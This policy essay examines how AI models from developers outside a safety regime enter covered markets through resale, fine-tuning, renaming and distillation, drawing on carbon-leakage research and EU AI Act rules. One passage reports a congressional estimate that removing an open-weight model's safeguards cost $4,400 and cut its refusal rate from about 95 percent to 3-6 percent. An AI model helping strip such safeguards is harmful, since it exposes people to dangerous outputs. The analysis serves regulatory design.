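# Rules of origin for AI models: keeping safety rules from being bypassed through producers they do not cover

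## How a model can bypass a safety regime that covers only some producers

A rule of origin is a legal test that assigns a product to a country or a producer so that some other rule can apply to it. Customs officers use such tests to decide, for example, which tariff applies to a shirt sewn in one country from cotton grown in another. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because AI safety regimes (laws or agreements that require developers to do things like test their models or report incidents) tend to bind only some developers, depending on their location or size. A regime's covered market is the territory or group of buyers it protects. The developers it binds are covered producers, and the rest are non-covered producers.

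The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies often deploy AI systems built in other countries, and that harm can occur far from where a system was trained. So a model from a producer the safety rules do not cover can reach buyers inside the covered market, often through an intermediary that modifies, renames, hosts or resells it. A rule of origin would determine whose model it counts as when it enters that market.

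### What crosses the border

A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Kimi K3, one of the largest models, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Ferrari (2026) in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, an opinion piece for the Atlantic Council think tank. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in a little over three hours. Copying a model takes almost none of the enormous amount of computing needed to train it, and there is no physical shipment for customs to inspect.

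Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an account, which makes the model a hosted service. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats the two as points on a scale, with fully open models, whose makers also publish the code and training data, at the far end. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, explains that the owner of a proprietary model can restrict its use and change its safeguards as new risks appear, whereas people who download a model can alter it and remove the safeguards. The categories overlap in practice, since any company can download open weights and sell hosted access to them.

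Changing a downloaded model is routine. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, often to one company's data. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, with little or no new training. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which passes on some of the existing model's abilities without copying its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes using several of these methods in sequence as standard practice. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), congressional investigators estimated that this cost $4,400 for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

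### Five routes into a covered market

These techniques, together with ordinary commerce, give a non-covered producer's model five ways in.

The simplest route is direct sale, in which the lab offers its own app or hosted service to buyers in the covered market. The lab sells under its own name, so regulators know whom to pursue. In 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Italy's regulator blocked the company from processing Italian users' data, and Australia barred the app from government devices. Ferrari notes that these measures all addressed an app that sends what users type to servers in China. They do not apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Frankfurt, which can run without sending data elsewhere.

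A renamed fine-tune is harder to spot. An intermediary downloads the weights, trains them a little further, and sells the result under a new name. The chairmen of two US House committees, whose investigation supplies most of the evidence below, wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin.

Sometimes the importer is the firm that will use the model. A domestic company downloads foreign weights, adapts them and builds its own product on them, as the American coding platform Cursor did when it based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

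A developer's model can reach a buyer through a server in a third country. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarvam, an Indian lab with backing to build a sovereign Indian model, has drawn criticism in India for reselling DeepSeek. A company like Sarvam could host the model, and a buyer in a covered market who opened an account with it would have a contract with an Indian company and would never hold the weights.

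Finally, a developer can train on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The American company Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of its open-weight model Inkling, and US agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale. Distillation copies no weights, so a rule that defined origin by weights alone would not apply to it.

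A model can also pass through several of these routes. Ferrari describes the model on a laptop as the end of a chain. Someone distilled it from a flagship model, a platform then quantized it (stored its numbers less precisely so that it fits smaller hardware), a vendor perhaps fine-tuned it, and no one tracks its lineage.

### The worked chain

An invented example, called "the worked chain" below, illustrates this with numbers. It counts FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. AI law usually measures models by the number of FLOP used to train them.

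| Firm | Location | What it does | Training compute it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Outside the regime | Trains an open-weight model and excludes the covered market in its licence | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| Firm B | Outside the regime | Changes the model, weakens its safeguards and renames it | 4×10^23 FLOP |
| Firm C | Inside the covered market | Trains the renamed model further and sells an app built on it | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |

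Firm B adds compute equal to 1 percent of Lab A's, and Firm C adds 40 percent, so Lab A supplied about 71 percent of the 5.64×10^25 FLOP behind the finished app. The app's users never see Lab A's name, and Firm C may not know that Lab A exists. Lab A can point to a licence that barred use in the covered market. A regulator who examined only the last company in the chain would see a domestic company selling a domestic product.

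### American companies already in Firm C's position

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor.

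Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving. One model was so deeply integrated into a larger system that replacing it could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost at once.

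The committees are open critics of these models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that announced the findings, bore the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models", and the chairmen's foreword compares the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. DoorDash's answer about switching is hard to reconcile with the word "addicted". The committees' stance is a reason for caution about their forecasts, but less of a reason to doubt the usage figures, which came from the companies themselves. The committees call the three companies illustrative, so the figures establish that the practice exists at scale in large firms but do not measure how common it is.

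For the wider picture, the committees relied on downloads from the leading repository of open models, where Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the total over the preceding year. Download share is only a rough measure of use, because one copy may serve 80,000 conversations a day while another sits unused on a researcher's disk. But traffic data also suggest that Chinese models are widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hosted models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

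Better numbers are hard to get because someone who downloads open weights needs no contract with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had none and had paid no Chinese developer anything. With no invoices or import records to count, spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use the technology, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) observes. The product itself may not reveal its origin either. The public learned of Composer 2's Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, had urged policymakers to ground their actions in a detailed understanding of real-world deployment, but getting that for just three companies took a congressional investigation.

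### "Laundering" without a launderer

None of the three companies appears to have been trying to evade a safety rule. Bot Mutiny's reporter read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of them had broken a law. Their reasons were commercial. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), a July statement from the House Homeland Security Committee, acknowledges that American firms may choose Chinese models for lower costs, greater customization and less reliance on a few proprietary providers. Airbnb reportedly preferred Qwen to American models because it was cheaper and faster, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who welcomed the report, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese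 open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies ignore security in pursuit of a lower upfront cost, which a firm can do without trying to evade a rule.

People sometimes describe these chains as "laundering" a model. Here the word means only that the model escapes a rule that would have applied if its original developer, subject to the regime's duties, had supplied it directly. It doesn't imply intent or illegality. In the worked chain, Firm B might be evading the rule deliberately, or it might be a small company that liked Lab A's model and wanted its own brand on it. The same app reaches the covered market in both cases.

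*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision", a term from legal scholarship that combines "avoidance" and "evasion", for ways of staying outside the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, without clearly breaking it. Bypassing a rule does not require crossing a border. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model was trained with slightly less compute than the threshold at which legal duties begin. Instead of training a bigger model from scratch, the developer fine-tunes the existing one with an additional amount of compute that is also below the threshold, though the total exceeds it. If the law counts each training run separately, the developer has complied.

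A rule that required proof of bad intent would therefore miss many of the cases it was meant to cover. Regulators would also have to investigate the motives of Airbnb's engineers and deliberate evaders alike, which seems a poor use of their time when the question is whether the model is safe.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse

A government may want to close these routes to keep unsafe models out of its own market or to reduce unsafe development worldwide. Advocates of origin rules often argue as if achieving the first aim would guarantee the second.

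Excluding a model from a market can protect customers there, but it puts little pressure on the developer while the weights are free. If a new rule made Airbnb and DoorDash stop using every Chinese model, their customers would no longer deal with those models, and the American market would be protected. The Chinese developers would lose no revenue, since neither company was paying them, and could go on training as before. This may change, because the committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer with paying customers in a covered market could lose revenue by ignoring its rules.

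Relocation also affects the aims differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term regulatory arbitrage for firms that move to avoid stricter rules. If a developer leaves a regime's territory but keeps selling into it, a rule of origin could still cover those sales. If it sells only elsewhere, the covered market is no worse off, but the developer now works under no duties.

Keeping untested models out of a market also does not prevent every harm there. The committees describe a run of breaches at large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Rules about which models Korean companies may buy would have done little to stop an attacker who could download one for free. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related argument to Hall: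 once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This is an objection to rules meant to make the whole world safe by controlling a few domestic producers. It is a weaker objection to a rule meant only to ensure that an assistant talking to 80,000 people a day in the covered market has passed that market's required tests.

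So a designer has to say which aim a rule serves before anyone can judge it. If Firm C abandons the renamed model and Lab A trains the next model exactly as it trained the first, the rule has fully met the market aim without advancing the worldwide one.

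## How much activity escapes partial rules: evidence from climate policy

A rule of origin costs money to write, obey and enforce, so its designer first needs to estimate how much activity would escape without it. AI safety rules are too new to have a long record, but climate policy has one. Since 2005 the European Union has made power stations and heavy industry pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, through a market in emission permits called the EU Emissions Trading System. Many of their foreign competitors paid nothing, and economists have since looked for production that moved abroad to avoid the charge.

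### The leakage rate

Economists call this movement carbon leakage, and they express it as a ratio. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, use the standard formula:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the regime ÷ reduction in emissions inside it

If covered producers cut their emissions by 100 units and producers elsewhere add 12, the leakage rate is 12 percent and world emissions fall by 88 units. A rate above 100 percent means the policy raised total emissions, which could happen if foreign factories were much dirtier than the ones they replaced. A negative rate means emissions elsewhere fell too.

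Both numbers in the ratio are differences from an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. If foreign emissions grew by 30 units over the same years, but economic growth abroad would have added 18 of those anyway, only 12 count as leakage.

The most direct cause of leakage is lost competitiveness. A cement maker that pays for its emissions has to raise its prices or accept a lower margin, and a rival that pays nothing can take some of its customers. Leakage can also happen more slowly, through investment. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes companies that cut output in Europe and raise it elsewhere from companies that keep their European plants running but stop expanding or renewing them.

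Climate policy can also raise emissions elsewhere without any company moving. According to *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, when regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices for those fuels drop and people elsewhere burn more. But a company that develops a cleaner process for its European plants may install it in its foreign plants too, lowering emissions the policy doesn't cover.

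### What simulations predict

Most estimates of the leakage rate come from simulations, usually with a computable general equilibrium model. This is a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Researchers run the model once without the policy and once with it, then compare each region's emissions.

Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012. The Harvard brief summarises work by Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford, who compared several models using the same starting data and the same task, in which a coalition of developed countries acts alone to cut global emissions by 10 percent. Both analyses included scenarios with a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The newest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen,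 Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers 25 simulation studies of carbon markets.

| Source | Leakage without border adjustment | Leakage with border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion | Typically 5 to 25 percent, mean 14 | Typically −5 to 15 percent, mean 6 |
| Harvard Project on Climate Agreements | 5 to 19 percent, mean 12 | 2 to 12 percent, mean 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | −8 to 90 percent, mean 27, with both kinds of scenario pooled | |

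Part of the difference between 14 and 27 percent comes from which models were used. Chen and colleagues found that models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 points lower than narrower models, many of which cover only energy or a single heavy industry. Böhringer, Dube and colleagues (2026) warn in *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* that simulated effects of border adjustments vary considerably with modellers' assumptions, including how strongly supply and demand respond to price. So a figure like 12 percent is best read as a plausible order of magnitude for a coalition of rich countries.

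Leakage falls as the coalition grows. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each additional 10 percent of global emissions that a scheme covers lowers the estimated leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points. They cite one simulation in which leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28 percent to 3 percent once China joined the EU's effort. Measures against leakage, such as border charges, lowered the rate by another 9 points on average.

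Branger and Quirion also found higher leakage in simulations with a high Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of the same product. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency in individual studies but found no statistically reliable effect across their sample.

### What economists found afterwards

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for leakage within multinational companies that already operated on several continents, where they thought it would be easiest to find. They used the regional emissions that 1,122 companies disclosed to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit, for 2007 to 2014. The EU system covered 261 of these companies. If the regulated companies had been moving production out of Europe, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen relative to its share of the other companies' emissions. The researchers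 found no sign of this and ruled out any leakage rate above 14 percent. Regulated companies cut their emissions both inside and outside Europe.

Their paper includes a theoretical model that helps explain the result. A company shifts emissions abroad only if it can replace European production with foreign production more easily than its customers can give up the product. Otherwise the carbon price raises its costs everywhere, its worldwide sales shrink, and its foreign emissions fall too.

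The 14 percent ceiling offers limited reassurance, because the 12 percent average in the Harvard exercise falls below it. The method also cannot detect when a European company loses customers to a wholly foreign one. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) add in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* that such survey data cover only some large public companies, which may underreport.

Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, studied goods traded across borders instead of emissions inside companies. They calculated the emissions released in making these goods and compared them with four measures of how strictly the EU system treated each industry. They found no evidence of leakage.

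Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but not for countries such as China and India. They used data on 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. A country with a target imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have, and the goods it imported were about 3 percent more carbon-intensive. The evidence was robust in at least five of the industries, including basic metals and paper. The 8 percent is a share of earlier imports, so it is not a leakage rate, which would be a share of the emissions that the country cut at home.

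More recent work on Europe has also found a shift toward suppliers outside the carbon market. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) uses the customs records of French manufacturers up to 2019 to compare purchases of regulated materials, such as steel and cement, with purchases of goods the carbon market does not cover. For the average manufacturer, the share of imported regulated materials that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7 to 34 percent. The chance that a company bought a given regulated material from outside the carbon market at all rose from 10.5 to 14 percent. Most of the companies doing this did not pay the carbon price themselves but were customers of companies that did, which puts them in roughly the position of Firm C.

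Känzig and colleagues linked more than 1,500 multinationals with operations in Europe to almost 16,000 African subsidiaries and estimated emissions around each site from spatial data. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around the African subsidiaries of French companies grew about 2.4 percent more than around those of German companies. Multinationals with more exposure to European carbon prices also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed about the same.

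Chen and colleagues' review suggests that relocated investment is the best-documented way for activity to escape partial rules. The pooled estimate for investment was large and statistically significant, though it rests on only four studies. The estimates for international trade in goods and for transfers within companies were close to zero and not significant. The investment effect appeared even in China's regional pilot carbon markets, within about three years and at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

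### Why the measured effects are smaller, and what follows

On average, the simulations predict more leakage than economists have found, mainly because the real rules were mild. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that the EU issued too many permits in the first phase of its market, from 2005 to 2007, so prices were very low and companies had little reason to cut emissions or move them. The EU also gave free permits to the industries most exposed to foreign competition, and a company that receives most of its permits free loses little by staying.

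Moving goods also takes money and time. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it far can cost more than avoiding the carbon price saves. Chen and colleagues point out that most models omit transport costs, so they may overstate how much trade responds to carbon prices.

Some of the gap arises because the two methods measure different things. A simulation adds up every channel, including the fall in world fuel prices. A study of French importers or of multinational companies measures one channel in one group. It captures almost none of the fuel-price effect, because a lower oil price reaches regulated and unregulated companies alike.

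This evidence doesn't show that a strict rule would leak as little as a lenient one. Naegele and Zaklan's data covered 2004 to 2011. Coster and colleagues argue that the system did not constrain companies before the 2010s, and they find significant leakage in their own data only from 2013. In their simulation, a carbon tax of €100 a tonne reduced the emissions embodied in French companies' purchases by just 0.42 percent, partly because companies switched to foreign suppliers. With an equal charge on imports, the reduction was 3.07 percent, about seven times as large. The simulation covers one country and holds total spending fixed, so it can't be used to estimate a worldwide leakage rate, but it suggests that the case for a border rule strengthens as the domestic rule tightens.

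In the Chinese pilots, by contrast, investment moved even though the carbon price was far below Europe's. The pilots covered only some regions of one country, so a Chinese company could build its next plant in another province without dealing with a foreign government or a new currency. Electricity markets in the United States behave similarly. Chen and colleagues report that the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in a group of northeastern states, led to more imports from gas-fired plants just outside the region. How much activity escapes a rule depends on how easily the activity can move as well as on how strict the rule is.

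### Reshuffling: California's imported electricity

California shows how activity can escape a rule even when the rule covers imports. When the state launched its carbon market for electricity, about a quarter of its power came from other states, according to *The trouble with resource shuffling* (2012), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. If the market had covered only power plants inside California, utilities could have avoided it by buying more coal power from outside. The state therefore made the company that first delivers imported power to its grid responsible for the emissions from generating it.

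To apply this, regulators had to decide where a unit of electricity originated. Power from every plant mixes on a shared grid that covers the western states, so nobody can trace a particular unit from a dam in Washington to a kitchen in Los Angeles. An importer could instead show a contract with a particular plant. San Francisco Public Press' *California's hunger for low-carbon power could hurt other states* describes a distinction between "specified" power, which has a known source, and "unspecified" power, to which regulators assign an estimated carbon content. The EU's newer carbon border mechanism has offered importers default values for a similar purpose.

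Changing a contract is much easier than changing a power plant. Suppose a coal plant in Arizona sells all its power to California and emits 100 tonnes a day, while a dam in Oregon sells the same amount of power to Nevada and emits nothing. If the two buyers swap contracts, California's recorded emissions fall by 100 tonnes a day, although both plants run as before. Nevada's recorded emissions rise by the same amount, so the leakage rate is 100 percent. Economists call this reshuffling, in which sellers send compliant goods to the covered market and the rest elsewhere without changing total production.

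California banned resource shuffling but struggled to define it. A utility that drops a coal contract may be helping to close the plant, or it may be handing the same power to someone else, and the paperwork looks much the same either way. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, complained that the unclear ban was discouraging companies from selling power to California. The state had also planned criminal sanctions for importers, but backed down after one of the commissioners warned of serious harm to the West's economy.

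Regulators wrote a list of "safe harbors", transactions that would not count as reshuffling. Danny Cullenward, a researcher and persistent critic of the policy, argued that these exemptions left little of the ban in force. *California's carbon market is leaking* reports an estimate by Cullenward and a colleague that utilities could leak between 108 and 187 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by using the exemptions to divest from six coal plants, roughly as much as the whole market was expected to cut. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) then examined early trades and concluded that emissions had already leaked at scale.

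Reguant, Fowlie and Petersen (2021) modelled the power market under several ways of assigning carbon to imports and found significant potential for leakage through reshuffling. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Caron, Rausch and Winchester in which California's market had a leakage rate of 45 percent with no restriction on imported electricity, and 9 percent when the market covered imports and an effective ban stopped reshuffling. Most of the protection from such a rule therefore depends on regulators being able to enforce the ban.

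These simulations have critics too. A report from the University of California, Berkeley, called the rearrangement of imports "laundering." Legal Planet's review of it, *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013), agreed that the incentive was real but objected that the model gave companies few ways to respond other than shuffling, which biased it against finding genuine cuts.

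The California Air Resources Board's *Resource Shuffling FAQ* defends the state's programme on the grounds that total emissions from electricity across the western grid have fallen since it began, whereas rising emissions could have been a sign of leakage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency itself credits much of the improvement to cheaper natural gas and renewable power. Emissions in neighbouring states could have fallen for those reasons and still have been higher than they would have been without reshuffling, and the leakage rate depends on that difference.

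A similar pattern may be starting in steel. Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India ...*, matched Indian steelmakers' export records with estimates of their emissions. During the trial phase of the EU's border mechanism, when importers had to report emissions but not yet pay for them, high-emission producers sharply reduced their sales to the EU, while low-emission producers kept theirs steady. Vriz and colleagues think this is what the EU intended. Whether the change reduces global emissions depends on whether the high-emission producers made less steel or found other customers.

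### How far the comparison holds for AI

Reshuffling completely defeats a carbon rule because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it. With AI, this applies only to harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks. If a rule is meant to protect customers in the covered market, a developer still meets it by selling them a tested model, even if it sells an untested one everywhere else.

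AI is more prone to leakage than steel because models cost so little to copy. A foreign mill that takes over a European rival's customers has to make and ship more steel. Once Lab A has published its weights, a thousand more companies can use them at no cost to the lab. Companies can also switch models quickly, to judge by DoorDash's answers to Congress, and could presumably move to a non-covered model as fast as away from one. In a simulation, this ease of switching would correspond to a high Armington elasticity.

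The finding that carbon leakage shrinks as more countries join a climate agreement is also less reassuring for AI, because models are so easy to copy. A country outside the agreement can supply only as much steel as its mills can make, while a single uncovered lab that publishes a good model can supply the whole world. Rules covering 90 percent of AI developers could therefore still leak badly if one of the remaining developers is strong.

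Leakage is partly offset when a developer tests and corrects a model for the covered market and then ships the same version everywhere. Doing so costs almost nothing extra, and the developer may prefer it to maintaining two versions. Buyers outside the regime then get the safer model too, much as the multinationals in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' study also cut emissions outside Europe. This offset applies only to companies that sell in the covered market, so it does not apply to Lab A.

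Compliance costs also scale differently. A carbon price applies to every tonne of emissions, so a steelmaker's bill grows with its output. Much of the cost of a safety regime is fixed for each model, because a developer runs the tests and writes the reports once, however many people use the model, though monitoring and incident reporting costs do grow with use. Suppose compliance costs $10 million per model. A developer earning $5 billion a year in the covered market would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue to comply for one model, which gives it little reason to leave, while a developer earning $20 million there would spend half.

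An open-weight developer may earn nothing in the covered market. Any compliance cost then exceeds the revenue it protects, and the cheapest response is a licence that excludes that market. Lab A chose such a licence in the worked chain. The licence costs it nothing, and the weights still reach Firm C.

Carbon policy also suggests that even a small cost can change where companies buy. In Coster and colleagues' simulation, a €100 carbon tax raised the price of French manufactured goods by less than 1 percent, yet French companies moved some of their orders abroad.

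Some stages of AI production can move abroad more easily than others. Chen and colleagues report that investment leakage is stronger in industries that need less capital and so can move more easily. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, which take years to build and use a great deal of electricity, although a lab can rent capacity in another country without moving its researchers. Modifying a model requires far less computing. With 1,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, Lab A's training run would take about 15 months and Firm B's changes less than five days. Firm B could do its work almost anywhere, so a duty that applied only to companies modifying models inside the covered market would be easy to avoid.

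Direct evidence about AI companies is mostly individual cases of a company withholding a product. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the country's data protection regulator objected to its use of personal data, and restored the service about a month later with new disclosures and age checks. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU in 2024, citing EU competition rules, and released them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable.

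Meta's terms for that model, Llama 3.2, are the closest real counterpart to Lab A's licence. They barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, but made an exception for end users of products that contained them. A company outside the EU could therefore build an app on the model and offer it to Europeans. These cases show that companies do hold products back, sometimes only briefly. However, they concerned privacy and competition law, not safety testing, and there are too few of them to estimate a leakage rate. They also provide no evidence on whether labs move their training, which is harder to observe because a company may train abroad for cheap electricity as much as for light regulation.

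Even with better data, there would be no obvious unit to count. Carbon economists can compare a German steel mill with an Indian one because both emit the same gas. Suppose a safety regime leads a covered developer to withdraw an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a month, and 12 million of those conversations move to Firm C's app. The leakage rate is 12 percent if measured in conversations but zero if measured in training compute, because Lab A would have trained its model anyway.

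The leakage rate could be far higher if measured in harm. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous request, that the withdrawn assistant refused 95 percent of these, and that Firm C's app, with its weakened safeguards, refuses only 5 percent. The withdrawn assistant gave 5,000 dangerous answers a month, and Firm C's app now gives 11,400 more than before, a leakage rate of about 230 percent. These numbers are invented, but the rate rises from 12 to 230 percent only because it counts dangerous answers instead of conversations.

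The leakage rate also excludes any use of non-covered models that the regime did not cause. If Firm C chose the renamed model because it was free, and would have done so under any law, leakage is zero even though an untested model still serves the covered market. Designers therefore need a separate estimate of how much of the market already runs on models outside the regime. That share may be a larger problem than leakage, since companies like Airbnb reportedly chose Chinese models for commercial reasons.

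## Binding whoever brings a model to market, whatever its origin

A government could require anyone who supplies a model to the covered market to meet the same duties, whether that supplier trained the model, downloaded it from a foreign lab or bought it from a reseller. A government worried about Firm C's app may then not need to know where its model came from. Product safety law often works this way. Toys sold in the EU, for example, must meet the same safety requirements wherever they are made.

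A rule that applies to whoever supplies a model also covers models that companies adopted because they were cheap or fast. A leakage rate leaves those models out. If such a rule worked perfectly, a rule of origin would add nothing to it. The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt at such a rule so far, and its difficulties show where a model's origin still matters.

### How the EU defines a supplier

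Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic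 risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Article 2 also covers companies outside the Union when people inside it use their AI systems' output. If a company in Singapore ran a credit-scoring system on its own servers and sent the scores to a bank in Madrid, the Act could apply to it even though it had sold no software in Europe. But this clause covers only AI systems, meaning a model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable, so it does not bind the developer of the model inside the Singaporean system.

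"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository, offering it through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own servers and building it into a chatbot or a mobile app. When a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company runs, the developer is the provider.

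Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Friedl (2025) points out that authorities can fine representatives too, so representatives have a reason to choose their clients carefully. Providers of openly licensed models need no representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

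The Act regulates importers and distributors of AI systems as well as providers, but for models it regulates only the provider, as the European Commission explains in its published answers to companies' questions. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the Union market does not have to check whether the model complies. So when a model's developer never sold it in Europe, regulators cannot turn to an importer and have to find someone who counts as the provider.

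### When the developer has excluded the Union

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover the case where a developer supplies a model only outside the Union and a customer builds it into a product that later goes on sale in the Union. The Commission treats the model as on the Union market from that sale and normally treats the developer as the provider. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into products meant for sale there, the company that integrated the model becomes its provider instead.

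The guidelines bind nobody, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Some developers exclude the EU in their licenses, but not always completely. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it kept a clause from Llama 3.2 that bars EU users from Meta's multimodal models but not from products built on them. The clause covers the whole Llama 4 family, because every model in it is multimodal. The Commission's exception requires a developer to exclude such products too, so there is a good argument that Meta remains the provider of the model inside an American company's Llama 4 app sold in Paris.

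Tencent went further with HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024. Its licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids licensees to use the model or its outputs there. This looks much closer to the clear exclusion the Commission has in mind.

Neither licence stops a European from downloading the files, and only the developer can sue over a breach. A developer that wanted to avoid European duties has little reason to sue. A licence that excludes the EU also fails the Commission's test for a free and open-source licence, which must let anyone use the model. A European company that builds on such a model therefore cannot claim the lighter documentation duties that the Act allows for smaller open models.

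### Who answers for the worked chain

If the EU is the covered market, Lab A used 4×10^25 FLOP, four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative and test the model, but the licence clause frees it from all three duties.

Firm B is not covered either. It added 1 percent to Lab A's compute, far below the one-third threshold above which the Commission usually treats a modifier as a provider, and it sells no app in the Union. Responsibility therefore falls on Firm C, which integrated the model and sells the result. Firm C's training added 40 percent, so it would probably count as a provider on that ground too. The exclusion rule matters most for a company that adds no training, because nothing else would make it responsible for the model.

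A lawyer for Firm C could still object that the Commission wrote the exclusion rule for models that first change hands outside the Union, while Firm C is inside the Union and got the model from Firm B. On that view, Firm B placed the model on the Union market when it supplied Firm C, and anyone who retrains and renames a model has "developed" one. The duties would then fall on Firm B, which is outside the Union and has probably appointed no representative. The guidelines don't settle whether this reading is correct.

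### Could Firm C comply?

As the provider of a model with systemic risk, Firm C would have to meet duties about a training run it never saw. It could meet some of them well. It has the weights, so it can test the model for dangerous abilities, measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and train it to refuse more of them. It can also monitor its own app and report serious incidents.

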